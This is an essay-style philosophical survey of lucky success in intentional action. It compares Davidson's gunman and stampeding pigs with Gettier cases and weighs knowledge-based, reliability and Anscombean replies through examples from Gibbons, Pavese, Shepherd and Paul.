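# Lucky success in action: consequential deviance, Gettier cases, and the replies from knowledge, reliability and competence

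## The gunman, the pigs and Gettier's cases

Philosophers of action study what separates the things people do from the things that merely happen to them, and what it takes to do something intentionally. Usually, a person who tries to bring something about, and brings it about by trying, has done it intentionally. Since at least the 1960s, philosophers have discussed exceptions known as deviant or wayward causal chains. In these cases a person's attempt causes the result she wanted, but through such an odd accident that few people would say she did it on purpose.

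The theory of knowledge has a similar, more famous puzzle. The American philosopher Edmund Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that someone can believe something true, with good evidence for it, and still not know it, because the belief is true only by luck. Many philosophers treat the two puzzles as instances of one problem and expect a solution to either to carry over to the other. Others think the resemblance is superficial.

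### The causal theory of action and the pigs

On the causal theory of action, an action is intentional when the agent's intention, or her belief and desire, causes it in the right way. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum, in *Action*, their entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, call it possibly the most widely accepted theory of intentional action. They illustrate its appeal with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and believes he can get both there. Either desire, with the matching belief, would make sense of the trip, but suppose that Larry went for the haircut. Causal theorists can explain the difference by saying that his desire for a haircut caused him to go and his desire for cream soda did not. Philosophers who hold that reasons make an action intelligible without causing it need another way to distinguish the reason Larry acted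 on from the one he merely had.

The modern form of the theory comes from Donald Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), and so does its best-known problem, which appears in the 1973 essay "Freedom to Act". A man tries to kill someone by shooting him. He misses "by a mile", but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. Davidson credits the example to Daniel Bennett and says only that the way things went "throws in doubt" whether the man killed his victim intentionally. Later writers, including Geert Keil in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, consider it clear that the killing was not intentional.

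For Davidson, one action can have many descriptions and be intentional under only some of them. If I flip a switch to turn on the light, I do both intentionally, but I may also alert a burglar without knowing it. Similarly, the gunman intentionally pulled the trigger and shot at the man, but he startled the pigs unintentionally, since he had no thought of doing so. His shot also killed the man, but the killing is harder to classify. He wanted to kill the man and believed that shooting would do it, and this desire and belief caused the death. If such causes were enough to make an action intentional, he would have killed the man intentionally. Intention, cause and outcome are all present, but something needed for an intentional killing is still missing.

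Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum point out that the same method can be used against any definition on which a bodily movement is an intentional action whenever certain mental states cause it. The method is to look for a causal path from those states to the movement other than the normal one. Adding the phrase "in the right way" rules out all such cases, but the phrase only names what the definition was meant to explain.

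The pigs are a case of consequential deviance. A basic action is something an agent does without doing anything else in order to do it, such as moving a finger. In consequential deviance, the basic action goes as the agent intended, but the intended outcome comes about by a route he did not plan. The unplanned part of that route, here from the shot through the stampede to the death, is the detour. In basic deviance, the intention, or the belief and desire, causes the bodily movement itself in the wrong way. Davidson's example is a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that it makes him loosen his hold, though he never chose to.

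As Keil observes, the gunman has at least done something intentionally, namely shoot at his victim, while the climber has done nothing intentionally at all. The line between the two kinds of case does not run along the agent's skin. Keil quotes an example of Ralf Stoecker's, in which a man tries to cure his nausea by injecting himself with a substance that in fact has no effect. He is so clumsy with the needle that the pain makes him vomit, and the vomiting cures him. The oddity lies wholly inside his body, but he did give himself the injection on purpose, and the case belongs with the pigs. (Other writers call the gunman's kind of deviance external, secondary or non-basic, and the climber's internal or primary. The labels do not line up perfectly.)

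### Davidson's doubts about "the right way"

An obvious repair is to require that the outcome come about as the agent planned. Davidson considers a version from the Australian philosopher David Armstrong, who requires the chain of causes to match, at least roughly, the agent's practical reasoning. The gunman presumably reasoned that pulling the trigger would fire the gun, that the bullet would enter the victim's body, and that the wound would kill him. His reasoning did not include the pigs, so the killing fails Armstrong's test, as it should. Davidson says he is not sure whether the difficulty of unplanned external routes can be overcome.

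His pessimism is about the climber's case. He says he despairs of spelling out how beliefs and desires must cause a movement if they are to be the agent's reasons for it, a problem that "seems to me insurmountable". This is easy to miss because the two examples stand a page apart and people often retell them together.

Davidson's reason for despair has to do with laws. If someone did state the complete conditions under which an intentional action of a certain type always follows, that statement would be a law of human behaviour. It would not need the word "cause", which he thinks we use where we lack detailed laws. If the law mentioned only beliefs and desires, it would still look like a truth of definition, and it would rely on notions such as an "overriding" desire, which we can identify only by seeing which desire the person acted on. A serious empirical law would have to describe its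 conditions in physical or behavioural terms, and Davidson argues in other essays that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. He therefore gives up the definition but keeps the theory that reasons are causes, though nobody can say in full how they must cause an action. In the introduction to the collection, he admits that this contradicts a footnote in his first paper on the subject, from 1963, where he had hoped for a statement of sufficient conditions.

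Keil calls this view "Davidson's defeatism" and defends it. One may accept the argument about the climber and still hope to say something useful about the gunman. The events between the trigger and the death involve only a bullet, a noise and some animals, so the problem of linking mental to physical vocabulary does not arise again at each step. That leaves room for theories of consequential deviance, which most of the later proposals that invoke knowledge or skill try to provide.

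Armstrong's test probably fails as such a theory, because plans are coarser than events. Keil remarks that every course of events departs a little from what the agent expected, and that most such departures are harmless. The test has the opposite problem when an agent's plan is so sparse that nothing could depart from it. In *Knowledge in Action*, John Gibbons (2001) describes a man called Bobby who plants a bomb in his uncle's house, moves to a safe distance and presses the button on a remote control. Bobby has no idea how such devices work. A government satellite, there to prevent such bombings, intercepts the signal and sends the uncle a warning, and by bad luck the frequency of the warning sets off the bomb. Bobby's whole plan was to press the button and thereby blow up the house, and he did so. Yet Gibbons holds that he did not blow it up intentionally. Good information about the device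 justified Bobby's belief that pressing the button would work, but something else made the belief true. Gibbons writes, "This is like the original Gettier examples".

### Gettier's job applicants

Gettier attacked the definition on which a person knows something if and only if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. He found versions of this definition in Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer, and something like it in Plato. His argument assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false. It also assumes that if she is justified in believing one thing, sees that it entails another, and accepts the second on that basis, she is justified in believing the second.

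Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted the coins in Jones's pocket and found ten. Smith thus has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket. From this he correctly deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, and he comes to believe it.

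But the president was wrong, and Smith will get the job. Smith also has ten coins in his own pocket, though he does not know it. So it is true that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, Smith believes this, and his evidence supports it. All three conditions hold, but Smith still does not know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, because the coins in his own pocket make the belief true, and he based it on the coins in Jones's. Alvin Goldman (1967), in *A Causal Theory of Knowing*, notes that Bertrand Russell had made essentially the same point in 1912.

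Set beside each other, the two stories go through the same stages.

| | The gunman | Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The victim's death | A true belief about who will get the job |
| Good ground | He has a gun and shoots at the victim | The president's word, and a count of Jones's coins |
| Expected route fails | The bullet misses | Jones does not get the job |
| Rescue by chance | The shot stampedes the pigs | Smith has ten coins too |
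| Aim met | The victim dies | The belief is true |
| What is missing | He does not kill intentionally | He does not know |

The comparison is weakest in the second row. Gettier stipulates that Smith's evidence is strong, whereas nothing in the story suggests that the gunman had much chance of hitting anything, and Keil even calls him unpractised. For a proper match, the gunman would need a good rifle, a clear view and years of training, and a sudden gust would have to carry the bullet wide. These changes make little or no difference to the verdict on the killing, but the need for them shows that the original example was not designed for the comparison.

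The table leaves out that the gunman's own belief looks like a Gettier case. He presumably believes that he will kill the man by firing. The pigs make that belief true, and if he is a good shot it is also justified. The story then contains both a lucky success and a luckily true belief about how to succeed. Gibbons blames the belief. One could equally say that the luck in the success is enough to stop the killing from being intentional, and that the belief plays no part. Some philosophers doubt that the match between the gunman's story and Gettier's cases has any bearing on intentional action.

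### The same gap in the theory of knowledge

Goldman's response to the puzzle is an early sign that knowledge and action share a difficulty. He works from Gettier's other case, in which Smith has excellent evidence that his friend Jones owns a Ford. Smith picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones owns no Ford, and the car Smith saw him drive was a rental, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Goldman points out that Brown's being there had nothing to do with why Smith believed the sentence. He proposes that a person knows a fact if and only if the fact is causally connected in an "appropriate" way with her believing it.

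Goldman needs the word "appropriate" here for the same reason that the causal theory of action needs "right". In one of his examples, a reporter observes an event and reports it to his newspaper, but a misprint makes the story state the opposite. A reader overlooks the word "not" and so believes what really happened. An unbroken chain of causes runs from the event to the reader's true belief, just as one runs from the gunman's intention to the death, yet the reader does not know what happened. For knowledge by inference, Goldman therefore requires the knower to reconstruct the important links in the chain correctly. This is very nearly Armstrong's remedy for action, and it has a similar weakness, because Goldman concedes that it is difficult to say in general which links are important. He also deliberately leaves the list of appropriate processes open, in case we later accept new ones.

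Goldman refers his readers to the sciences for the details of perception and memory. According to Keil, he did the same for action in a 1970 book, where he left it to neurophysiologists to explain how wants and beliefs characteristically produce intentional action. Keil objects that physiologists would have nothing to look for, because deviant causal chains break no laws of nature and we draw the distinction between right and wrong routes ourselves. The objection seems strong against anyone who hopes to identify deviance by physiological study. It has less force against an account based on what the agent knows or can reliably do, since nobody would expect to discover that by examining a single causal chain.

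### Luck, reliability and safety

Luck is often harmless. For example, someone who happens to glance out of the window at the right moment still knows what she saw. Epistemic luck is luck that stops a true belief from being knowledge. Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023) report in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action* that epistemologists have long believed luck can do this. Agentive luck is luck that stops a success from being intentional. In *Know-How, Action, and Luck*, Carlotta Pavese offers a reason to care whether a success comes from luck: we value a surgeon's know-how because it explains her success. By contrast, any explanation of the gunman's success has to include the pigs.

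Both definitions identify a kind of luck by its effect but don't explain what it consists in. Attempts to explain it usually appeal to reliability or safety. Reliability is a high rate of success over a specified range of circumstances. A belief is safe when it would not easily have been false, and a success is safe when it would not easily have been a failure. A reliable agent can have an unsafe success. For example, a marksman who hits nineteen times in twenty is reliable, but one of his hits may be unsafe if the target was about to drop out of sight and a moment's delay would have made him miss.

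Philosophers have taken four positions on the gunman. Some hold that intentional success requires knowledge, either knowledge of the means, as Gibbons argues, or the knowledge of what one is doing that Elizabeth Anscombe made central to action. Others require the agent to succeed by a reliable route under their control, and *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control* argues that control excludes the damaging luck without requiring knowledge. Ernest Sosa and his followers require the success to manifest the agent's competence, as an archer's hit can display his skill. A fourth position is that action has no Gettier cases, so the theory of knowledge will not explain whatever is wrong with the gunman's success.

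## Requiring knowledge of the means

Knowledge of the means is knowledge that a particular way of acting is a way to reach the end. For example, someone who opens a door intentionally usually knows that turning the key will open it. Pavese and colleagues use the name "Knowledge Hypothesis" for the view that such knowledge matters: "Intentional action is (in part) explained by knowledge about how to perform it." The words "in part" leave room for other conditions, and the case of the pigs will show that at least one other is necessary.

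### From attempts to successes

Gibbons begins with a limit on what beliefs and desires can explain. Alice wants to stop her car at a red light and believes that pressing the pedal will stop it. Her belief and desire don't explain why the car stops, since a driver with the same belief and desire might have faulty brakes. By the same reasoning, they don't explain why she presses the pedal, since it might be stuck, or why her leg moves, since someone might have glued her shoe to the floor. They explain only why Alice tries to stop, and Gibbons thinks that an explanation of mere attempts leaves out most of what we want to understand about people's behaviour.

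Explaining the success therefore means adding something about the world. One option is to list the facts on which stopping depends, such as working brakes and a shoe free of glue. Gibbons objects that completing the list would take a mechanic for Alice, a locksmith for someone fixing a lock and a physicist for someone splitting an atom, so that "the study of psychology becomes the study of practically everything". It is simpler to add that Alice's belief about how to stop is true, which rules out all the failures at once. The same explanation can also cover different people. Greg stops his station wagon by pressing a pedal, and Marcia stops a motorcycle by squeezing a lever. Their beliefs about how to stop differ, but both are true, which helps explain why they both stopped.

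A true belief about the means is not enough, however. Gibbons imagines Cindy, who buys a lottery ticket and wins. If the lottery is fair and she knows that the odds against her are a million to one, she does not win intentionally. Now suppose that the lottery is still fair but that she believes, with good evidence, that someone has rigged it in her favour. Her belief that she will win by buying a ticket is now true and justified, but she has no more influence over the draw than before. Gibbons concludes that Cindy lacks knowledge in this second case. She wins intentionally only if someone really has rigged the lottery and she knows it. Similarly, he thinks that to know how to do something is roughly to have a plan that works, and not by accident.

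Yuri Cath objects that buying a ticket is a hopeless way to win a fair lottery, whatever Cindy believes. Her win involves luck in the draw as well as in her belief, so the example does not show that luck in her belief alone would stop her from winning intentionally. Pavese accepts the criticism and changes the story so that Cindy believes the plotters have arranged for the shop to hand her the winning ticket. There is no plot, but the shop happens to hand her the ticket that wins. Pavese argues that buying the winning ticket is a perfectly reliable way to win, so the only luck left is in Cindy's belief, and she still does not win intentionally.

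The repair seems doubtful because it makes Cindy's method reliable by building the result of the draw into the description of what she buys. By the same reasoning, any gambler who wins at the races used a perfectly reliable method, backing the winning horse. If the draw came after the sale, Cindy was lucky in the draw, and if the organisers had already fixed the number, she was lucky in which ticket the shop gave her. Either way, some of the luck is still outside her belief.

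### What the agent has to know

An agent can do something intentionally without knowing that she will succeed. In Davidson's example, a man presses hard on a page to make ten legible carbon copies and doubts that he will manage it, but if he does, he has made them intentionally. The agent also need not know that her method usually works, since a baseball player who fails nineteen times in twenty may still hit the ball intentionally on the twentieth. Pavese therefore requires the agent to know that she is "sufficiently likely" to reach the end by the means she uses, with a threshold that varies with the task.

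Pavese (2021), in *Knowledge, Action, and Defeasibility*, adds that an agent can have this knowledge by being confident enough, without any concept of probability. Suppose a woman enters a lottery with a trillion tickets, and a bomb will kill her uncle unless she wins. She cannot know that her ticket will lose, on a common view of lotteries, but she seems to kill him intentionally when it does. She does know that she is extremely likely to lose, and so to kill him.

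### Flukes and explanations

Pavese also argues for the view without relying on verdicts about lotteries and bombs. She holds that a good explanation shows that what it explains was no fluke. If someone drops a marble into a basin and it comes to rest at the bottom, one could explain this by tracing its path from the point of release. But a person who had only that explanation might think the marble ended there by accident. An explanation from gravity and potential energy is better because it shows that the marble would have ended there wherever one had dropped it.

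Pavese takes the next step from Daniel Greco, who uses it to argue that knowledge must be safe. Suppose a tourist in Rome believes, out of sheer optimism, that a train runs to the Colosseum from the station near her hotel. It does, and she gets there. But in many similar situations no such train runs, and the same optimism would have left her stranded. So her belief doesn't show that her arrival was more than a fluke, and it cannot explain the arrival the way the potential energy explains the marble's behavior. Only a safe belief could do that. Pavese applies this to know-how. We explain how the pirate Anne Bonny captured a ship partly by saying that she knew how to capture ships. If that is a good explanation, her know-how must involve a safe belief about the means.

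Pavese admits that the argument does not quite show that knowledge is required, since a belief can be safe without being knowledge. She also accepts that the success need not be safe in every respect. A bus could easily have hit the tourist even if she had known the way, so an explanation need only cover most similar situations, or only the relevant ones. The larger gap is that explaining successes in general does not show what every intentional success requires. Pavese allows that the baseball player hits the ball intentionally, but his one hit in twenty is close to a fluke by ordinary standards, and perhaps it has no explanation like the one in the marble case. If it has none, some intentional successes lack an explanation that only safe beliefs could supply.

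Pavese's later argument relies on the idea of control. An intentional action is under the agent's control, and an action that is too lucky is not. So if actions based on Gettiered beliefs like Smith's are always too lucky, they are never intentional. Pavese regards the premise that they are always too lucky as the controversial one. She defends it by proposing that a success is too lucky if the agent would have failed in many of the nearby situations in which she tried. An archer who knows how to hit the target will still miss in a few of these situations, because of a gust of wind or a distraction. An archer acting on a Gettiered belief can miss for those reasons too, and will also miss when her belief is false. She therefore fails in more situations than the first archer, and Pavese concludes that she fails in many.

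That does not follow, because more than a few may still be rather few. And the baseball player does fail in many nearby situations, so by this standard his hit is too lucky to be intentional. Pavese could count only situations so similar to the actual one that the player nearly always connects, but a Gettiered belief might also remain true throughout that smaller range. Shepherd and Carter (2023) raise a general version of this worry in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, arguing that intentional action and knowledge differ in how much failure they permit in similar circumstances.

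### Susie's cigarettes

The knowledge view does better with Katherine Hawley's example, which Pavese and others often use. Susie wants to annoy Joe and believes she can do it by smoking. Joe does not mind the smoke, but he is annoyed because she taps on her cigarette box, which she does whenever she smokes. So Susie lights a cigarette to annoy Joe and succeeds, but she does not annoy him intentionally.

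Unlike the gunman, Susie can reliably succeed, so a low chance of success cannot explain why she does not annoy Joe intentionally. The problem is that she does not understand how she does it. If a friend told her about the tapping, she could make the same movements the next evening, with the same effect on Joe, and this time she would be annoying him intentionally. This strongly supports the view, because only what Susie knows has changed.

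Pavese explains the case by a principle that many writers on both sides accept, that knowing how to do something goes together with being able to do it intentionally. Gilbert Ryle's clumsy man and clown both tumble, but the clown does it on purpose and knows how. Susie is able to annoy Joe, but she cannot do so intentionally because she does not know how. As an intellectualist about know-how, Pavese takes it to consist, at least partly, in knowing that certain means lead to the end.

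Susie's belief is false, however, so the example supports requiring true belief but does not by itself show that the belief must be knowledge. She is right that Joe will be annoyed if she smokes, and after enough evenings she would have very good evidence for this. Her mistake is to think that the smoking is what annoys him. Knowledge of the means must therefore include something about how the end comes about, not just which actions it regularly follows.

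### The marksman and the pigs

The pigs case tests this view if the gunman is the trained marksman whose bullet a gust carries wide. He was likely to kill the man by firing and had excellent grounds for thinking so. The gust does not show that he was wrong about the odds, just as losing a single bet does not show that it was a bad one. So he knew that shooting was a way to kill the man, which is knowledge of the means in Pavese's sense, but he did not kill him intentionally.

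Pavese and colleagues acknowledge the general point. They discuss a philosopher who intends to knock over his glass to distract his commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks the glass to the floor. He doesn't knock it over intentionally, but, as they say, he still knows how to knock it over.

A defender of the view could answer that the marksman also believed that this very shot would kill the man. The pigs made that belief true, so he did not know it, and his case would be like that of Gibbons's bomber, Bobby, who knows nothing about the satellite that sets off his bomb. But the baseball player hits the ball intentionally without knowing that this very swing will hit it. Any knowledge requirement demanding enough to exclude the marksman would therefore also exclude the player.

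The view must therefore add that the end has to come about through the means the agent knows. But the marksman did, in a sense, kill the man by shooting, since there would have been no stampede without the shot. So "through the means" has to cover how the shot was supposed to work, and it's hard to say in how much detail.

Pavese suggests in a footnote that one can break an intentional action down into steps that are all intentional. She applies this to Chisholm's case of a man who plans to murder his uncle for an inheritance. The plan agitates him so much that he drives wildly and kills the uncle by accident. His nervous driving, which was part of what led to the death, was not intentional. The principle as Pavese states it does not exclude the marksman's killing, though one might say that he frightened the pigs unintentionally too. It requires only that there be some way of breaking the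 action down into intentional steps, and the marksman's killing has one, with the firing as its only step. If the principle required every step in the most detailed breakdown to be intentional, it would exclude ordinary shootings as well, because nobody intends to sever a particular artery in a particular place.

Gibbons's diagnosis of Bobby is that one thing justified his belief and another made it true. This suggests a better requirement, that the success come from whatever the agent's knowledge rests on. The marksman's knowledge that shooting kills rests on what bullets do to the people they hit, but his victim died from something else. The requirement allows small departures from the plan, since a bullet that enters an inch to the left of where he aimed still kills in the usual way. Gibbons remarks that if the satellite trick became the standard way of blowing people up, a person who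 relied on it could have knowledge and would act intentionally. That fits the requirement, since her knowledge would then rest on the satellite.

With this addition, it is unclear how much the knowledge requirement still contributes. Suppose we required only that the end come about in the way the agent expected, without requiring knowledge. The marksman, Susie and the Cindy who wrongly believes in a plot would all fail this test. So would Bobby, if relying on the device counts as expecting it to work as it normally does. In all these cases, the mismatch between the expected route and the actual one seems to explain the verdict on its own.

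A knowledge requirement explains more in cases where the agent succeeds by exactly the expected route. Pavese discusses Fred, who can prevent a nuclear explosion only by typing a ten-digit code into a computer. He guesses the code and the reactor shuts down as designed, but Pavese holds that he did not shut it down intentionally. According to Pavese, Kieran Setiya disagrees. Fred's not knowing that these digits would work could explain Pavese's verdict, but so could his negligible chance of guessing them. Separating these explanations requires cases in which agents act on well-supported beliefs that are true only by luck and reach their ends by the planned route. Pavese and colleagues report experiments on such cases and take the results to favour the Knowledge Hypothesis.

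### Acting without the belief

Intentional action does not require knowledge of the means if an action can be intentional when the agent has no belief about how or whether she will succeed. Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, uses two examples to argue that this is possible. In one, from Alfred Mele, someone knocks at Mele's office door while he is typing. He answers the knock intentionally but recalls no belief that he probably would, and he sees no need to suppose that he had an unconscious one, since the intention could produce the action without it. Mele proposes the weaker condition that a person who intends to do something must not believe that she probably won't do it.

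This example seems easier to answer. Few people think about their chances of success while getting up to open a door, but Mele would surely have been astonished to find that he couldn't open it. On Pavese's later account, that confidence may be enough to know that one is likely to succeed.

The other example is Setiya's. Mary's arm was paralysed and has now healed, but she does not believe that it has. She tries to clench her fist and succeeds. Setiya holds that she clenches it intentionally, though she did not believe that she could.

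Pavese gives two replies, which do not fit together well. At first she denied that the clenching is intentional. She argued that basic actions must be available for planning, and that a person who did not believe she could clench her fist once could not plan to clench it twice in a row. Shepherd answers that Mele's weaker condition leaves basic actions just as available for planning, so the point does not favour a belief requirement. In her later paper, Pavese says the example raises no difficulty, because an agent in this position knows that she *might* succeed by intending to. If knowing this is enough, the requirement is very weak. Fred also knows that he might stop the reactor by typing ten digits at random, so ignorance of the means could no longer explain why he does not stop it intentionally. Pavese could require the agent to know that success is likely enough, not just possible, but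 Mary, who thinks her arm is still paralysed, may not believe that it is likely enough.

### Dan, Dave and Harriet

In Shepherd's examples, the agents do have beliefs about what they are doing. Dan and Dave, sprinters who have trained together since childhood under one coach, have exactly the same beliefs about how to sprint. The coach never lets them race each other or see their times. Dan reliably runs the 100 metres in under ten seconds, while Dave cannot. When each simply intends to run fast, Dan finishes in, say, 9.92 seconds and Dave in 10.06. Shepherd holds that Dan intentionally runs a sub-ten-second race and that Dave lacks the ability to do so. Since their beliefs are the same, those beliefs do not explain the difference.

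Shepherd expects the reply that Dan does not do this intentionally, because he is unaware of his time. He answers with another of Mele's cases, in which Mele emails his daughter to make her laugh. Mele makes her laugh intentionally, even though he is not aware that she is laughing when she opens the email. An intellectualist might say instead that Dan has learned some rule for running that Dave has not. Shepherd then stipulates that they follow the same rules and differ only in physical features such as the elasticity of their calf muscles.

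The email case differs from Dan's race because Mele intended to make his daughter laugh, whereas Dan intended nothing about ten seconds. It is natural to say that Dan ran fast intentionally and happened to do it in 9.92 seconds, much as someone may intentionally flip a switch and unknowingly alert a burglar. Anyone who accepts this description will reject the race as a counterexample. The difference in muscles also does not show that beliefs are unnecessary. Gibbons compares the agent's knowledge to the oxygen in a fire, which we rarely mention when we explain the fire by a short circuit. If only one of two houses burned down, oxygen would not explain the difference, but neither house could have burned without it. The example does challenge intellectualism. If Dan really can do something intentionally that Dave cannot, and know-how goes with the ability to act intentionally, then Dan knows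 how to do something that Dave does not, although they have the same beliefs.

Harriet, a high jumper, has an eyesight defect that makes her believe the bar is higher than it is. She therefore plans to jump with more force than she would otherwise choose, and she reliably clears the bar. Without the defect she would clear it less often. Shepherd concludes that a plan can be good, in the sense of reliably leading to success, without being accurate, and so intentional action does not require knowledge.

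Harriet is wrong about the height of the bar, but the Knowledge Hypothesis concerns the means, and she also believes, truly, that jumping this hard will take her over. Pavese makes a similar point about ball players who think they watch the ball all the way into their hands, when their eyes jump ahead of it. They may have true beliefs about how they catch as well as false ones. After a season of clearing the bar, Harriet presumably knows that jumps like this one succeed. Susie's record does not help her in the same way, because she is mistaken about which of her actions annoys Joe, whereas Harriet does clear the bar by jumping hard.

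Harriet's first jump is a harder case. She has no record to rely on, and she infers how hard to jump from a false belief about the height. Her conclusion is true only because the defect happens to correct for her usual tendency to jump too low, so it looks like a Gettiered belief. If intentional success requires knowledge, she doesn't clear the bar intentionally on her first attempt but does after enough successful jumps, even though she still jumps in the same way.

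## Requiring knowledge of what one is doing

The marksman knew a way to kill his victim, since he knew what bullets do to people, but it is less clear that he knew he was killing him. Some philosophers think he did not kill the victim intentionally because he lacked this knowledge. On their view, a person does something intentionally only if she knows, while doing it, that she is doing it. The idea comes from Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* (1957) inspired the main rival to Davidson's causal theory.

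### Anscombe's practical knowledge

Anscombe picks out intentional actions with the question "Why are you doing that?", understood as a request for the agent's reason. An agent can reject the question by answering that she was not aware of doing it, or that she knew it only by observation. *Acting as a Reason* illustrates both answers with someone who dials a friend's number by sitting on her phone. She is unaware of the call and does not make it intentionally. If she then hears the ringing and realises what has happened, she knows that she is calling her friend, but she still isn't doing it intentionally.

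The knowledge that goes with intentional action must therefore have some other source. Anscombe calls it practical knowledge, and *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* (Frost 2012) starts from a story that helps to show how it differs from ordinary knowledge. A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man buys margarine. If the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record. If the man's own list has "butter" on it, he made the mistake in the shop, and it would be absurd to correct it by changing the list. An agent's knowledge of her own action is like the list in that it guides what she does. Anscombe borrows a phrase from Aquinas for this, calling practical knowledge "the cause of what it understands". Shepherd and Carter point out that Aquinas used the idea mainly for God's knowledge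 of his creation.

In *Deviant Formal Causation*, Paul (2011) explains how ordinary people could have such knowledge. Suppose a man moves his arm up and down, which works a pump, which fills a cistern. These events make up one act of filling the cistern because he thinks of each as a way of doing the next. Unlike an onlooker, he doesn't have to watch to find out what he is doing, because his own thought helps make it true that he is filling a cistern. He still needs his eyes to do the job well, and normally to learn that he has finished. His practical knowledge is only that the action is under way.

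Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, calls the resulting requirement the knowledge thesis: necessarily, an agent is doing something intentionally only if she knows that she is doing it.

### What the gunman does not know

Suppose the marksman fires and turns to run before he can see the result. As the herd charges, he thinks, "I am killing him." Like his earlier belief that the shot would kill the man, this belief is well grounded but true only because of the pigs, so he does not know it. The knowledge thesis therefore correctly implies that he does not kill the man intentionally.

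If he stays to watch, he soon learns that he is killing the man by way of the pigs. But he learns this by observation, as the caller learns from the ringing, and the killing is no more intentional than before. This is a good reason for Anscombe's followers to insist on practical knowledge, not just knowledge.

The marksman's lack of knowledge might still be only a sign of what went wrong. His belief about the killing is true by luck because the killing came about by luck. If so, the luck in the success explains why he lacks knowledge, and his lack of knowledge cannot also be what is wrong with the success.

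Anscombe's followers can answer that this objection treats the marksman's thought like the detective's record. If an agent's thought helps to make an event the action it is, then a gap in the thought can be the source of the trouble. In the marksman's thinking, pulling the trigger fires the bullet and the bullet causes the wound, and nothing connects the stampede with his purpose. This answer puts the explanation in the right order, but it now explains the verdict by the mismatch between the route he had in mind and the route events took. That mismatch also seemed enough to explain the verdict when the issue was his knowledge of the means. Whether his thought would otherwise have counted as knowledge seems to add nothing to the explanation.

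An example of Kirley's supports this suspicion. In a country where nearly every apparent gun is a toy, a man happens to pick up one of the few real ones. According to Kirley, he does not know that his gun is real, so he doesn't know that he would hit a target if he tried. But if he fires at a target and hits it in the normal way, he surely hits it intentionally. Kirley adds that the man may have carried the gun for months. His luck in acquiring it does not weaken his control over what he does with it today. If the marksman were in this country and his bullet hit, he would kill intentionally while lacking knowledge, just as he lacked it with the pigs.

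The example depends on the claim that the man doesn't know he has a gun, and epistemologists disagree about such cases. On Sosa's theory he may well know it, since he recognises a real gun by normal eyesight. Kirley also points out that Anscombe required less than knowledge of the means. She allows that an agent can bring something about intentionally with only an opinion about what her steps will cause, provided "the opinion is correct".

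### Horst's argument against the causal theory

Anscombe's followers assume that an intention is not just one more cause among others. David Horst argues for this assumption in *Actions and Accidents*. He observes that when someone acts intentionally, it is no accident that she is doing what she intends to do. He thinks the structure of the causal theory prevents any version of it from accounting for this.

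Paul explains how the complaint arises. Causal theorists impose two conditions on an intentional action: an intention must cause it, and it must match what the agent had in mind. These conditions are independent. A person can imagine building a squirrel house, or wish for one, without any intention that would cause her to build it, and something can match what she had in mind although no intention caused it. Both conditions may therefore hold by coincidence. The philosopher whose shaking hand knocks over his glass meets both, since his intention caused the glass to fall and he had wanted it to fall. A causal theorist can add a condition to tie the two together, but someone may then find a case in which that condition also holds by accident.

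Horst proposes that an intention is a special kind of cause, one that essentially represents its effect. A short circuit, by contrast, causes a fire without representing anything. If we treat an intention as a cause of that ordinary kind that also happens to have a certain content, what it represents could match what it causes by coincidence. Horst's proposal is meant to rule this out. Paul describes related views using Aristotle's distinction between an efficient cause, which sets a thing going, and a formal cause, which makes it the kind of thing it is. On these views, the agent's thought is the formal cause of her action. The philosopher's case is then merely a spasm followed by a falling glass, and there is no action with an odd history to explain.

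This seems to handle the glass case better than the pigs case. The philosopher's thought did not shape the movement of his hand at all, whereas the marksman's thought did shape his aiming and firing. The marksman's intention also represented its effect, in the sense that he intended the man's death and the man died. To exclude the killing from intentional action, Horst would have to hold that an intention also represents the route to its effect, and we would again have to ask in how much detail. The view Paul describes has a similar gap. On that view, the agent's thought makes what happens an intentional action as long as the agent understands the circumstances and the world "does not radically refuse to cooperate". This proviso sets aside cases like the pigs but gives no way to identify them, which a theory of consequential deviance should do.

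### The two gardeners

Paul argues that the appeal to practical knowledge leads to its own form of deviance. In an example she adapts from Anscombe, two gardeners pump water into the cistern of a house, moving their arms in the same way. Each knows that the water contains poison and that the people in the house, a gang of evil politicians, will drink it. When someone asks the gardeners why they are poisoning these people, one says he wants to get rid of them so that another party can take over, and the other says he doesn't care about that and just wants to earn his pay.

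One gardener wants a change of government and intends to poison the politicians. The other wants his pay and foresees the poisoning as a side effect. Both know, without watching themselves, that they are pumping, filling the cistern and poisoning the household. If such knowledge is what makes an action the action it is, the second gardener also poisons the household intentionally. Paul calls this "deviant formal causation" because the action gets its form from something the agent knew but was not aiming at.

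She considers several solutions. The gardeners answer "Why?" differently, but what people are willing to say cannot settle what they are doing, since people often disown what they fully intended. The gardeners may have reasoned differently, but both knew about the poison before they decided, and both concluded that they had sufficient reason to go ahead. One could also accept Henry Sidgwick's view that people intend everything they foresee, though Anscombe called it obviously wrong.

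Appealing to desires does not help either. Jonathan Bennett noted that a bomber who wants to terrify a population needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends, yet he surely intends to kill them. A test based on desires therefore misses some intended results. It can also count unintended results as intended, because the indifferent gardener might be a reluctant sadist who would enjoy the deaths but do nothing extra to bring them about.

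Paul's own answer is that an intention is a commitment to bringing something about, not a kind of belief. If the household switched to bottled water, the murderous gardener would look for another way to poison them, while the indifferent one would go on pumping. The causal theorist can say that the murderous gardener's commitment to the poisoning causes this difference.

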